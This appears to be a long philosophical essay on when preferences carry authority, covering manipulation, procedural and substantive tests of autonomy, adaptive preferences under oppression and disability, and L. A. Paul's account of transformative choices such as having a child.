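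A similar series for preferences would start with Beth, continue with a woman whose designers gave her a love of work at birth and another whose parents drilled it into her, and end with Ann. Someone could argue that if Beth's love of work has no authority because it comes from factors beyond her control, then nobody's preferences have authority in a deterministic world. This is harder to accept than Pereboom's conclusion about blame. Perhaps we could stop blaming people, but a doctor must still give some weight to what a conscious patient wants. That is a good reason to think that a preference can have authority even if the person didn't control its whole history, and to look for a more specific problem in Beth's case.

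### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is the obvious candidate, and philosophers explain it in several ways. On one account, manipulating people means influencing them by bypassing their capacity to reason. This fits the brainwashing and Crisp's hidden frames of ice cream, but not Shakespeare's Iago. Iago plants Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's lodgings so that Othello will take it as evidence of an affair. Othello reasons from this evidence, though badly, and Iago's plan depends on his doing so.

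According to another account, manipulation is trickery. The manipulator leads someone into a mistake, which may be a false belief or, on the philosopher Robert Noggle's wider version, a desire or emotion that is inappropriate to the situation. Iago fits this account. But a husband might sulk for days whenever his wife plans a weekend away. She knows what he is doing and doesn't feel guilty, yet she still cancels the trip because she would rather have a peaceful house. He has manipulated her without leading her into a mistake.

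A third account identifies manipulation with pressure that falls short of coercion. On this account, the husband manipulates his wife by making it unpleasant, but not impossible, for her to go. The account fails for Beth, who was asleep and felt no pressure.

"Manipulation" may cover several kinds of influence with no single feature in common, and which kind a test excludes matters a good deal for the authority of preferences. A test that excludes bypassing applies whether or not anyone intended the change, so it could apply to brain injuries and perhaps to some adaptation. A test that excludes only influence by manipulators would allow many of the adapted preferences that worried Sen and Nussbaum. For example, Jayamma's employer may never have tried to influence what she thought of her wages.

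### Accidents, instant people and children

Suppose a man who has never cared for music has a stroke and wakes up with a passion for the piano. He can't get rid of it and doesn't want to. He takes lessons and is still playing twenty years later. The stroke bypassed his capacities for control as completely as the brainwashers bypassed Beth's, and nothing he valued before supports the change, so Mele's condition excludes his passion. Christman's revised test allows it, because he knows where it came from and is delighted with it. Most people would probably agree with Christman, at least about the man twenty years later.

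Someone who wants to keep Mele's condition could say that the pianist's passion was not his own on the morning he woke up, but became his own as he worked at it and built a life around it. This is plausible, and it resembles what Pettigrew says about Holt, whose attitude to childcare changed through doing the work. However, Beth could also spend twenty years working at philosophy. Unless the dean's involvement taints her preference permanently, she would by then have as good a claim to her values as the pianist has to his, even though the dean would still have wronged her.

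Some imaginary people have no history. Mele's Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs and values, and she can shed any value that she decides against. If Athena is possible, her values seem to be as much hers as anyone's, though she did nothing to acquire them. Mele does not claim that she is possible, but he allows for such cases by adopting only a negative requirement, that a person lack a certain kind of history, and leaving open whether she needs to have any history. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a replica of a person that forms by chance in a swamp, also has no history. Davidson would have denied that a being like Athena or Swampman has thoughts, since he held that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's past. For real people, the choice between a negative and a positive requirement makes little difference, because everyone has a past.

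People get their first values as children, from genes, parents and luck, before they can assess them. If a preference has authority only when the person has approved of how she acquired it, by standards that were already her own, then her first standards have no authority and can't give authority to later preferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *ab initio* problem.

A negative requirement avoids the problem, because a newborn has no capacity for control that anyone could bypass. But for the same reason, it rules out almost no preference instilled from birth. Parents who teach their daughter from birth that she exists to serve others bypass no more of her capacities than parents who teach their daughter to be honest.

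Older children do have some control, and Mele thinks this matters. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is just becoming responsible for what he does. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something nasty to a playmate. It seems unfair to blame him. He was not morally responsible for his old values, but he had contributed a little to them by learning from the consequences of what he did and adjusting his behaviour. McKenna disagrees about such cases. He argues that a child's first values are "just dumb luck" wherever they come from, so how she acquired them does not affect whether she is slightly responsible when she first acts on them.

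Christman's revised test handles the daughter's case better if her parents also kept her from asking questions, because he treats a severely restricted education as a distorting influence. It handles the case less well if they answered all her questions patiently, sent her to a good school and still convinced her that she mattered less than her brothers. McKenna suggests that the content of a child's first values is what matters, and that some content is so objectionable that it impairs moral agency. On this proposal, the parents' mistake was what they taught their daughter, not how they taught it. They may have used the same methods to teach her to tell the truth, which nobody would want her to unlearn.

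## Tests of content and social position

The parents who convinced their daughter that she mattered less than her brothers used methods that would have been harmless for teaching her almost anything else. Adults who accept a low place, as Thomas Hill's deferential wife does, raise a similar problem. In the description quoted at length in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry 2020), she buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and willingly moves to a new city so he can have a better job. She rarely forms interests of her own. She agrees that women are men's equals in mind and body, but believes that a wife's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud of how well she does it.

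Hill's deferential wife easily passes an endorsement test because she seems to have no reservations, whereas the obedient wife in Friedman's example at least disliked washing the dishes. Hill's deferential wife probably passes Christman's revised historical test too. If she learned that her mother had trained her to defer to men, she would think her mother had brought her up well.

Philosophers call tests like these procedural, or content-neutral, because they depend on how a person reflects on or acquires a preference, not on what she prefers. If it seems clear that the wife is not governing her own life, one response is to use a substantive test.

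### Can a neutral test be repaired?

Natalie Stoljar examines the best procedural reply in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). Christman's test treats a lack of exposure to alternatives as a distorting influence, so perhaps the wife's upbringing distorted her reflection. But every childhood leaves out most ways of life. A girl from a family of surgeons may never meet a shepherd, and we don't think this undermines her wish to study medicine. To say that the wife's upbringing distorted her reflection but the girl's did not, we need a view about which alternatives a child ought to know about. Stoljar concludes that procedural theories can exclude preferences like the wife's only by giving up their moral neutrality.

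The argument shows that a historical test needs some moral standard, but that standard could apply to education alone. A theorist could insist that every girl learn about women who live independently, and then accept whatever the girls later prefer, including deference.

Stoljar's earlier case, from 2000, supports a more demanding test. The sociologist Kristin Luker had studied women who had abortions after having sex without contraception, although it was available. She argued that the women had taken a rational risk, because using contraception had drawbacks in a society that stigmatised sexually active women. As Daventry reports, Stoljar agrees that the choices were rational but denies that they were autonomous, because the women had absorbed false norms about female sexuality and acted on them.

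Stigma can affect such a choice in two ways, however. A woman may think that carrying contraceptives in her handbag would make her a worse person, or she may reject that idea but fear what her boyfriend will think. Both women might weigh the drawbacks identically and take the same risk. Stoljar's diagnosis fits the first woman, but the second has no false belief about how women should behave, and her belief about her boyfriend is accurate.

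### Four conditions

Stoljar's 2000 account is a strong substantive one, meaning that it restricts the preferences and values that a person can act on autonomously. She acts autonomously only if she does not act on false norms that oppress her, such as the idea that a woman's worth depends on pleasing men. Susan Babbitt, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that the deferential wife would still choose deference if she knew everything and could vividly imagine an independent life, because inferiority to men is part of her sense of who she is. In 2014 Stoljar still thought that a moral standard was necessary, but no longer that it had to apply to the content of preferences.

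Paul Benson argues that a person is autonomous only if she regards herself as competent and worthy to answer for her own conduct. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a physician, treats her outbursts as a sign of mental illness. She trusts him and the medical science of her day, concludes that she is unstable, and loses confidence in her own judgement. She reasons as well as before, and because she has what look like good reasons for the change, she does not resist it. Benson still thinks she has lost her autonomy. Philosophers call his account weakly substantive because it requires an attitude to oneself but does not rule out any particular preference.

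Daventry proposes a related condition, that a choice lacks autonomy if a lack of self-respect is part of the best explanation of it. Suppose two women move to a new city for their husbands' jobs. One moves because she expects that she and her husband will both be happier there, and the other because she thinks her own wishes don't count. On this condition, only the second woman's choice lacks autonomy, although both women made the same choice.

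Christman's procedural version, in the Veltman and Piper volume, requires that a person be able to affirm the identity from which she acts, whatever that identity is. He holds that Bernice, a runner who now uses a wheelchair after an accident, has lost a significant degree of autonomy because she resents her situation and can't see her new life as worth having. Oddly, the deferential wife, who takes pride in her role, seems to meet his condition.

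Marina Oshana makes autonomy depend on a person's social circumstances. A person must have real power over the important matters in her life, with room to pursue goals that differ from those of anyone who might dominate her. Two women may become submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but if only one lives in a society where wives cannot leave, she is less autonomous. A serf is not autonomous even if he is content with his lord's rule. On this view, whether the deferential wife is autonomous depends largely on facts that Hill leaves out, such as whether she could support herself if she left.

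Andrea Westlund holds that to be autonomous, a person must be ready to answer other people's criticism of the commitments she acts on. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One listens and responds to objections, even if they don't persuade her, and the other is not prepared to do so. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. She regards her condition as content-neutral because it does not require any particular answer. Benson doubts this, because holding oneself answerable already involves applying some norm to oneself.

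The encyclopedia reports that the deferential wife would almost certainly fail Westlund's condition, because any answers she gave would rest on her husband's reasons. Yet in the fuller passage that Daventry quotes, she readily replies to feminists, accepts part of their case and explains where she disagrees. Her willingness to discuss her views does not show whether they ultimately come from her husband.

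### One woman, several verdicts

Stoljar discusses a case from Khader's work in which the tests give more widely differing results. In some poor households, women go without food so their husbands and sons can eat. An elderly Javanese woman recalled learning as a child that women should discipline themselves because they were superior to men, who had no self-control. Suppose she has thought about this, believes that fasting brings her closer to enlightenment, and prefers to eat less than she needs.

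| Test | What decides the matter | Verdict on her preference |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | whether she approves of it on reflection | allows |
| Historical (Christman, revised) | whether learning its origin would alienate her from it | probably allows |
| Content (Stoljar, 2000) | whether it rests on a false, oppressive norm | probably excludes |
| Sense of worth (Benson) | whether she sees herself as fit to answer for it | allows |
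| Real control (Oshana) | whether she could eat more if she wanted to | depends on her household |
| Answerability (Westlund) | whether she would respond to critics | depends on her |

The endorsement and historical tests agree because she is at peace with her upbringing. The content test gives a different result because it applies to the norm itself, but that result depends on how the norm is described. "Women should eat last" sounds oppressive, while "a person should master her appetites" is an ideal that many monks share. Stoljar allows that the woman may be acting out of self-respect, which on Henry Richardson's account could make her preference autonomous. Benson's condition does not exclude the preference, because the norm that keeps her hungry also gives her a high opinion of herself.

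### Does the verdict license interference?

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, criticises accounts on which autonomy consists partly in good social conditions. Oshana's is one, and so is the view in Stoljar's later work that a woman must be free to break oppressive norms. Khader's argument about paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good, goes as follows:

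1. People's autonomy entitles them to make the decisions about their own lives, and the usual principled objection to paternalism is that it violates that autonomy.
2. On the accounts in question, a person is fully autonomous only if she lives under conditions that do not oppress her.
3. Oppressed people do not live under such conditions.
4. So oppressed people are less autonomous than those who dominate them, whatever their powers of reflection.
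5. So they have a weaker claim to decide for themselves, and the usual objection gives them less protection.
6. Overriding the choices of oppressed people often leaves them worse off.
7. Feminists should therefore not adopt these accounts.

Khader supports the sixth step with the example of women who veil partly because their income depends on a shrine, which attracts visitors only as long as the women look pure. An outsider who closed the shrine to free them would take away their living. She adds that if opportunities are part of autonomy, force can seem to increase it. Clare Chambers has argued for banning breast implants, because a woman who refuses them on her own still faces the expectation that she have large breasts, while a ban might remove that expectation for everyone. On the accounts Khader criticises, a woman who wanted implants could count as more autonomous after the ban, and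 her loss would be easy to overlook.

The argument does not apply equally to all four conditions. Khader exempts Westlund's, which concerns a person's disposition and not the state of society. Stoljar's 2000 account and Benson's also concern the person's mind, so an oppressed woman with a firm sense of her own worth could pass Benson's test. Khader thinks any account on which oppressed people are less autonomous has this problem to some extent, but only accounts that require good social conditions make all oppressed people less autonomous by definition.

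Khader also doubts that these accounts can describe a character worth having. In her example, Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, gets better cases if she straightens her hair, dresses expensively and never seems angry. If an autonomous woman behaves as she would in a just society, Lydia should stop doing these things and accept the damage to her career. If an autonomous woman uses whatever opportunities her society offers, Lydia should carry on, and her compliance with racist and sexist expectations counts as a virtue. Neither is good advice for someone who wants to resist oppression without ruining herself.

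Critics object that substantive tests build the theorist's own values into the idea of self-rule, since people can govern themselves badly. Susan Wolf describes JoJo, who grows up admiring his father, a sadistic dictator, and adopts his values. Wolf denies that JoJo is free or responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. But his cruelty may still be his own. Friedman argues similarly that a woman who stays in an abusive marriage can be autonomous if her religious view of marriage is what she cares about most. She has ranked something else above her future autonomy, as people sometimes do. Friedman still considers her less autonomous than a woman who rejects such norms.

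A defender of Stoljar could reply that a preference for subservience is a special case, because it is a preference not to govern oneself. This reply is reasonable for the deferential wife, but it does not extend to the women in Luker's study, whose norms were about sex and not about who should make their decisions.

### Separating the two claims

Daventry answers Khader's kind of argument by rejecting its first step. Having the authority to govern yourself is different from governing yourself, and having the authority plausibly requires less. If the deferential wife always votes as her husband tells her, one can say that she isn't making up her own mind and still think it outrageous to take away her vote. On this view, the capacity for autonomy is enough to protect her from interference, even if she seldom exercises it.

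Critics also say it is disrespectful to call such women non-autonomous. Daventry replies that this would be disrespectful only if the women were autonomous, which is the point in dispute. Autonomy also comes in degrees, so we can admire how skilfully a woman manages her situation and still think that oppression has damaged her ability to direct her life. Daventry finds it more patronising to ignore the damage.

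Khader considers the separation ad hoc. She asks why good social conditions, if they are part of autonomy, should be the one part that has no bearing on interference, and why we should call them "autonomy" when we already have the word "opportunity". She also doubts that the separation holds in practice. Oshana herself accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to protect a person's autonomy, and according to a 2018 collection, some readers infer from such accounts that women's "bad" choices need not be respected. Foreseeable misuse is relevant to Khader's question of which concept feminists should adopt, although a few careless readers do not show that an account is false.

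Daventry's distinction at least shows that a preference can be non-autonomous without others being permitted to override it. The deferential wife's preference, like the arthritic man's preference for his tonic, is a poor guide to the person's good, but others must still respect it. On this view, though, judging her preference non-autonomous only identifies a harm and gives others a reason to improve her options, and Khader thinks we can establish both without that judgment.

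Khader would rather keep autonomy largely neutral about what people prefer and rely on her separate test of basic flourishing. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* defends the neutral account of autonomy, arguing that conditions on a person's past, present and future choosing can reveal oppressive socialisation without ruling out any preference, so deference can be autonomous. For the Javanese woman, combining neutral autonomy with the flourishing test works better than any test in the table. She may govern her life as well as anyone, but undernourishment is bad for her, and a health worker can tell her so and offer her food without first judging her ideal of self-discipline.

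It works less well for the deferential wife, who, like Benson's student with her beauty treatments, does not obviously lack any part of basic flourishing. A richer idea of a good life that included developing one's own interests would count her preference as bad for her. But that idea is as controversial as Stoljar's view of oppressive norms. Its advantage is that people can openly dispute it as a claim about how to live, whereas a test of autonomy can make the same claim look like a finding about her mind.

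Hill himself thinks the deferential wife makes a moral mistake, because she fails to treat herself as her husband's equal. She could make this mistake even if she governed her own life and were happy in it. This diagnosis would explain why her husband seems to wrong her if he accepts the new job without asking where she would like to live, even though she would have told him it didn't matter.

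## Defences of adaptive preferences

Hill's diagnosis of the deferential wife does not depend on whether limited options shaped her wants. That may be an advantage, because limited options shape so many preferences that if they discredited hers, they would probably discredit almost everyone's.

If we discount every preference that a person has because of what was available to them, the fox's distaste for grapes has no authority, but neither does a seventy-year-old's preference for walking over running, acquired when his knees gave out. The same goes for the preferences of a woman who moved to a small town for work and after ten years would hate to live in a city, and of a widower who has slowly come to like quiet evenings. The philosopher Ann Levey uses a definition about as broad. She counts as adaptive her love of meatloaf, which her mother cooked very well, and her aversion to high heels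 and make-up, which goes back to her brothers' ridicule when she first tried them.

A looser test accepts these people's preferences, but it also accepts many of the preferences that made philosophers worry. If we discount only changes that people do not notice, we accept the political prisoner's preferences, because he knew what he was doing. If we discount only wants that replaced earlier ones, we accept those of the woman who has never known a home without violence. And if we discount only preferences that people disown, we accept the obedient wife's preferences once she has learned to take pride in her kitchen.

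This overgeneralisation problem does not show that every test must fail, since a test can combine adaptation with another condition. Khader, for example, also requires that the preference be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing. But then somebody has to know what is bad for the person, and the test's result may depend only on the added condition.

### Bruckner's presumption

Donald Bruckner denies that adaptation usually counts against a preference. He assumes that ordinary preferences give people reasons to act, though other considerations can defeat those reasons. Past choices shape ordinary preferences too. A woman who became a vet because the veterinary school was nearby may now love animals far more than she otherwise would have, but people don't think she therefore lacks a reason to keep working with them. Bruckner argues that because ordinary preferences are shaped in this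 way, we should presume that adapted preferences are rational too.

Bruckner sets aside the fox who misjudges the grapes and considers only changes of taste. On his view, whether the new preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it. Suppose two men fail to get into medical school, become nurses, and now say they would rather be nurses than doctors. One thinks about how he came to feel this way and is glad of it. The other notices that he runs doctors down whenever he meets one, and wishes he could stop. By Bruckner's criterion, only the first man has a preference worth pursuing.

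On this approach, how the preference arose matters much less. Bruckner (2011) argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed through influences the person is unaware of.

The criterion is harder to apply when the appraisal has adapted too. Suppose a man left school at fourteen because his family needed his wages, and gave up his hope of becoming an engineer. At fifty he wants nothing beyond his warehouse job, and he approves of wanting so little because he regards ambition as vanity. But he came to regard ambition as vanity in the same years that he stopped wanting more, and both changes happened because they made the loss easier to bear.

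Bruckner could accept that the warehouse worker's preference is worth pursuing. He resists the view that people's talents determine which desires are worthy of them, and that someone who aims very low to avoid frustration therefore wastes her life. Alternatively, he could require better reflection. He admits that not all reflection is good enough, since a person might reflectively endorse circular preferences. He also thinks that requiring full critical reflection, with all the relevant information, asks too much, and he leaves the standard in between for later work. The warehouse worker would probably meet any such standard, because his reasoning contains no obvious mistake.

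We might learn more by asking him whether he would like his daughter to leave school at fourteen. If the idea dismays him, he applies his low opinion of ambition only to himself, which suggests that the opinion is a consolation. If it pleases him, he holds the opinion generally, though this may only mean that the adaptation was thorough.

Bruckner's view is most convincing as an account of what the man has reason to do. He likes his quiet life and approves of it, and it would be odd to tell him at fifty that he should be pursuing engineering. But his approval is poor evidence about whether leaving school early was good for him.

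### Barnes on disability

Many people with physical disabilities say that they are happy, and some say that they value being disabled. Sceptics answer that these people have adapted, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks this answer is usually unjustified. She holds that a physical disability does not by itself make a person worse off. It may be good for you, bad for you or "utterly indifferent for you", depending on what else is true of your life (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, 2026).

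Her main argument is aimed at Nussbaum's kind of account, on which a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense partly because its object is worse than the alternatives. It can be set out in steps:

1. To call a disabled person's preference adaptive in this sense, one must assume that being disabled is worse than not being disabled.
2. Whether it is worse is exactly what the sceptic and the disabled person disagree about.
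3. So the sceptic cannot use the label to dismiss what the disabled person says, unless there is independent evidence that disability is bad for people.

Early versions of Nussbaum's own list illustrate the danger. They included the use of all five senses among the capabilities a flourishing life requires, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. Since about 2000 she has written more generally of being able to use the senses, to imagine and to think. Anyone who used the early list to identify adaptive preferences would have discounted a deaf woman's satisfaction with her life because of a mistake in the list.

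Barnes also draws a parallel with other minorities. Most people now find it absurd to tell a gay man that he is happy being gay only because his preferences have adapted, or to tell a woman the same about being female. But Barnes points out that in the 1950s most people thought it common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, and she concludes that we should distrust similar intuitions about disability. Dismissing what disabled people say because of such intuitions can be what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads hearers to give a speaker too little credence. In a passage that Kazez (2016) quotes, Barnes adds that disabled people act on what they say, by going on pride marches and making art about disability.

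Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, thinks Barnes overstates the parallel. A sceptic who believes that blindness is a misfortune but being gay is not will use the adaptive explanation only for blindness. She can't expect it to persuade a blind person, but she may still reasonably believe it in private. Marsh adds that Barnes's appeal to past mistakes can also overgeneralise. A hermit with neither the capacity nor the desire for close relationships could say that this is just another way of being different, and remind us how often people have been wrong about minorities, but many of us would still think he is missing something.

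The hermit example weakens the argument from past mistakes more than it weakens the numbered argument. If we think the hermit is badly off, we owe him a reason other than the fact that he has adapted, and Marsh admits that the reasons he has heard do not make him confident.

Marsh also separates three claims that a disabled person might make. That person is the best authority on the first, "I value being blind." The second, "I would have been no better off with sight," is harder to know for someone who has never been able to see. Marsh likewise does not know whether he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than he is as a philosopher in Minnesota. The third, "Disabled people in general are no worse off," needs evidence about many people.

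### What disabled people report

For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent reported an excellent or good quality of life. The paradox is that most outsiders would regard their daily lives as undesirable. *The silver linings of Parkinson’s disease* reports that participants who answered positively tended to focus on the abilities they still had and to have found new ways of coping, while those who answered negatively often mentioned pain and fatigue.

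Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, a list compiled with the campaign group Not Dead Yet, cites a 1994 article on people with high-level quadriplegia. Of these people, 86 per cent rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17 per cent of the emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought their own quality of life would be average or better with the same injury.

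*Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) examines how far people's personal and environmental circumstances explain the paradox, using a much larger sample, the 18,760 participants in the Swiss Health Survey. The survey covers the general population, so the study does not rely on a small group of volunteers. But the study measured perceived health, and a deaf man can truthfully call his health excellent while finding his life lonely.

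Avram Hiller's literature review, *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (2023), is more useful on quality of life as a whole. He found that disabled people on average have significantly lower wellbeing than other people, and that prejudice and poor accommodation do not explain all of the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference is modest in most of the studies but large for certain disabilities, and Hiller also found strong support for the claim that most disabled people lead good lives. In *How Disability Affects Well Being* (2025), Hiller says his findings give some support to both sides.

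At least three things could explain why the ratings are so much higher than outsiders expect. Suppose a woman rates her life at 8 out of 10 before a spinal injury, at 4 just after it, and at 7 five years later.

A disabled person's life may really have improved as she adapted, because she learned new skills or found other ways to get much of what she valued. Much of what disabled people report is about what they do, which makes it harder to dismiss as a misleading feeling. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed help to change position every twenty minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, travelled, and took a blender out to dinner so that she could eat lobster with her friends.

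She may instead have lowered her standards, by giving up hopes of climbing mountains or by comparing herself with other injured people. Whether this is a real improvement depends on one's theory of welfare. A desire theorist can say she is better off, because more of what she now wants is within reach. A hedonist will agree only if she feels better. On an objective list theory, smaller goals make her better off only through whatever satisfaction they bring. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that people with the condition rated their lives higher than their caregivers did. The reviewers suggest that people with Down syndrome may have had little to compare their lives with, but also that caregivers may have been comparing those lives with their own.

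Or she may be using the scale differently, so that 7 now means "good for someone with my injury". One could ask her to rate the months after the accident again. If she now gives them a 7 too, her scale has shifted and her life may not have improved, though she may misremember those months. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, people rate their health against others of about their own age, but research suggests that such shifts cannot be the main reason patients and healthy people disagree. Healthy people also make mistakes when they imagine a disability, because they think mostly about what would change and underestimate how well people adapt.

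People who rate their lives highly may also be answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people living with a feeding tube and ALS, a progressive disease that weakens the muscles, found that when asked about their quality of life, participants named the good things they could still experience, rather than weighing good against bad or comparing the present with the past. If that is common, a high rating shows that there is much to enjoy in a life, but not that the illness has not made that life worse.

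The evidence does not support the idea that disabled people come to like whatever happens to them. In the 1999 interviews, pain and fatigue led people to describe their lives less favourably. Marsh cites Richard Lucas's work with two nationally representative surveys that followed people over time, in which long-term disability was associated with lasting changes in wellbeing. He also cites Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break very easily and who says she hates her disability but not her life. If adaptation were strong enough to make all positive reports worthless, we would expect few negative ones.

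Non-disabled people adapt too. Marsh notes that people today are not clearly much happier than people a century ago, although they live longer and are richer and better educated. If we discard disabled people's ratings because of adaptation, we should discard non-disabled people's ratings for the same reason. We would then have no ratings left to show that disabled people are worse off.

### Does adaptation explain anything?

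Barnes requires independent evidence that a condition is bad before anyone calls a preference for it adaptive. But someone who has that evidence could just say that the preference is for something bad. Dorsey concludes that adaptation gives us no reason to revise our theories of welfare or justice, though he takes no position on whether the standard examples are troubling.

A pair of cases supports him. Imagine two women who accept low pay because they think they deserve no better. One came to think so after ten years in a town where no employer paid more. The other had plenty of good offers but got the idea from a contemptuous father. Only the first woman adapted to limited options, yet whatever is wrong with her preference seems equally wrong with the second woman's. The runner with bad knees also adapted, but nothing is wrong with his preference. Other faults seem to explain the remaining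 examples. The fox has a false belief, Beth was brainwashed, and the prisoner suppressed something he cared about.

The best reply, I think, is one that treats adaptation as a reason to doubt the evidence.

Suppose that before a woman speaks, we think it equally likely that her life is going well or badly. If 90 per cent of people whose lives go well say that they are content, and 20 per cent of those whose lives go badly do, then her saying so raises the probability that her life is going well to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. If people with bad lives adapt, so that 80 per cent of them say that they are content, the probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. Her contentment is then weak evidence that her life is going well, because she would probably be content even if it were going badly. This can be true even if she has made no mistake and what she prefers is not bad.

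Dorsey could respond that a cheerful temperament would have the same effect, so adaptation is only one cause of the underlying problem, which is insensitivity to how life is going. That is fair, but causes matter to anyone deciding which reports to trust, and adaptation may well be the most important cause among people with few options. However, while the calculation gives a government reason to look beyond what people say, it gives a defender of the preference-satisfaction theory no reason to abandon it, because that theory does not treat preferences as evidence.

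Adaptation also matters when the council, like Beth's dean, wants to rely on a preference that it caused. The council can't justify cutting the bus by pointing out that the man now likes staying at home, though it could if he had always liked it. Dorsey might say that the fault lies in the council's conduct, but we can't explain what is wrong with its excuse without mentioning that the man adapted.

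### Which preferences each side would discount

The table applies four of the views to people whose preferences have adapted. Barnes writes only about disability, so her column extends her demand for independent evidence to the other cases.

| | Elster | Khader | Bruckner | Barnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner who now prefers walking | discounts only if the change happened unnoticed | keeps | keeps if he approves | keeps |
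| Woman blind from birth who does not want sight | probably keeps, as she gave up no earlier want | keeps if she has what basic flourishing requires | keeps if she approves | keeps |
| Warehouse worker who scorns ambition | probably discounts | unclear | keeps | keeps unless there is evidence that he is worse off |
| Political prisoner who no longer wants to see his children | keeps, as character planning | probably discounts | depends on his appraisal | discounts, as nobody disputes that the separation is bad for him |

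In every row, Dorsey would discount the preference only if it had some fault other than adaptation. Khader's and Barnes's views are closer than they may seem, because both need a standard of what is bad for people. They differ mainly in how much evidence they want before applying it to someone who disagrees. Of the four people, the warehouse worker is the one these philosophers disagree about most. If the council's evening classes were open to him and he said he had no use for them, Bruckner would see no reason to press him, but Sen would suspect that he had lost the courage to want them.

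In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, the philosopher Jessica Begon distinguishes preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's well-being from preferences that are an unreliable guide to what justice entitles them to. She argues that only the first kind is irrational. A wheelchair user who is content to stay at home may be right that her life is going well, and her local council may still owe her a ramp at the library.

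## Choosing an experience whose value cannot be known in advance

Suppose a surgeon offers sight to a woman who has been blind from birth and is content with her life. Disputes about adaptation concern how much weight other people should give her contentment, but she herself has to decide whether to accept. Because she has never seen anything, it is hard for her to say what sight would be worth to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks many of the most important choices people make are like this, including the choice to have a child.

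### What only experience teaches

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not learn without having it. One of Paul's examples is eating durian, a fruit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats some of the testimony she quotes, that durian smells like dead rats and that people either love it or despise it. Someone who has read this still doesn't know how durian tastes or whether they will love it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or sense of who they are. Eating durian seldom does this, but becoming a vampire, the example that opens Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, would presumably be transformative in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both.

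The epistemic half of the idea comes from the philosophy of mind. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour there. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue that not everything is physical, but Paul needs only the point that Mary could not have learned this in her room. Similarly, David Lewis thought that no description could teach him what Vegemite, an Australian spread he had never tasted, was like. Hearing that it resembles Marmite would not help someone who had tasted neither.

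Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that a person without children is in Mary's position. Mary doesn't know what red is like, so she doesn't know whether it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Similarly, a woman who has never had a child doesn't know how she will feel when she holds her newborn, or how that feeling will change her attitude to her career, her partner or her cat.

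### Paul's argument

Decision theory, the standard theory of rational choice, has people value each possible outcome of an option, multiply each value by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. They should then choose the option with the highest total, its expected value. Paul allows that real people can manage only rough values. Her argument, which Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out in a similar series of steps, goes as follows:

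1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person must be able to give each outcome at least a rough value.
2. People usually decide whether to have a child by asking what it would be like for them, so the value of the outcome depends largely on what it is like to live it.
3. Nobody can know what having a first child is like before having one.
4. So a childless person cannot rationally give that outcome a value.
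5. So a childless person who decides in this way cannot decide rationally, whether she chooses to have a child or not.

The conclusion applies equally to a man who is sure he would hate being a father. He may turn out to be right, but Paul would call this luck, since the man had no way of knowing.

Some people have other reasons to have a child, such as wanting to pass on their genes. Paul replies that the unknown value of living as a parent may be large enough to outweigh these reasons. She accepts that not knowing an experience's value doesn't always matter. If Australia paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, it would be reasonable to take the money without knowing how it tastes.

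Decision theorists also have rules for cases in which people don't know the probabilities. One rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can follow it by ordering the plain steak instead of risking rubbery seafood. But the diner has eaten bad seafood before and knows roughly how bad it would be, whereas someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how bad the worst outcome of trying it would be. According to Paul, it doesn't help to list "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome, because she still wouldn't know how intense the disgust would be.

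A woman could ignore her own expectations and look at how parenthood has worked out for others. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against one purely because childless people do better on average. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally's own feelings about children play no part in her decision. Paul's book describes such a decision as lacking authenticity. Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience* that, on Paul's view, an authentic choice is one a person makes from her own point of view, by imagining herself living each outcome. Even if someone miraculously learned the value of parenthood in some other way, a choice based on that knowledge would not be authentic. So the choice whether to have a child cannot be both rational in the usual way and authentic. Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovering what the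 new life is like.

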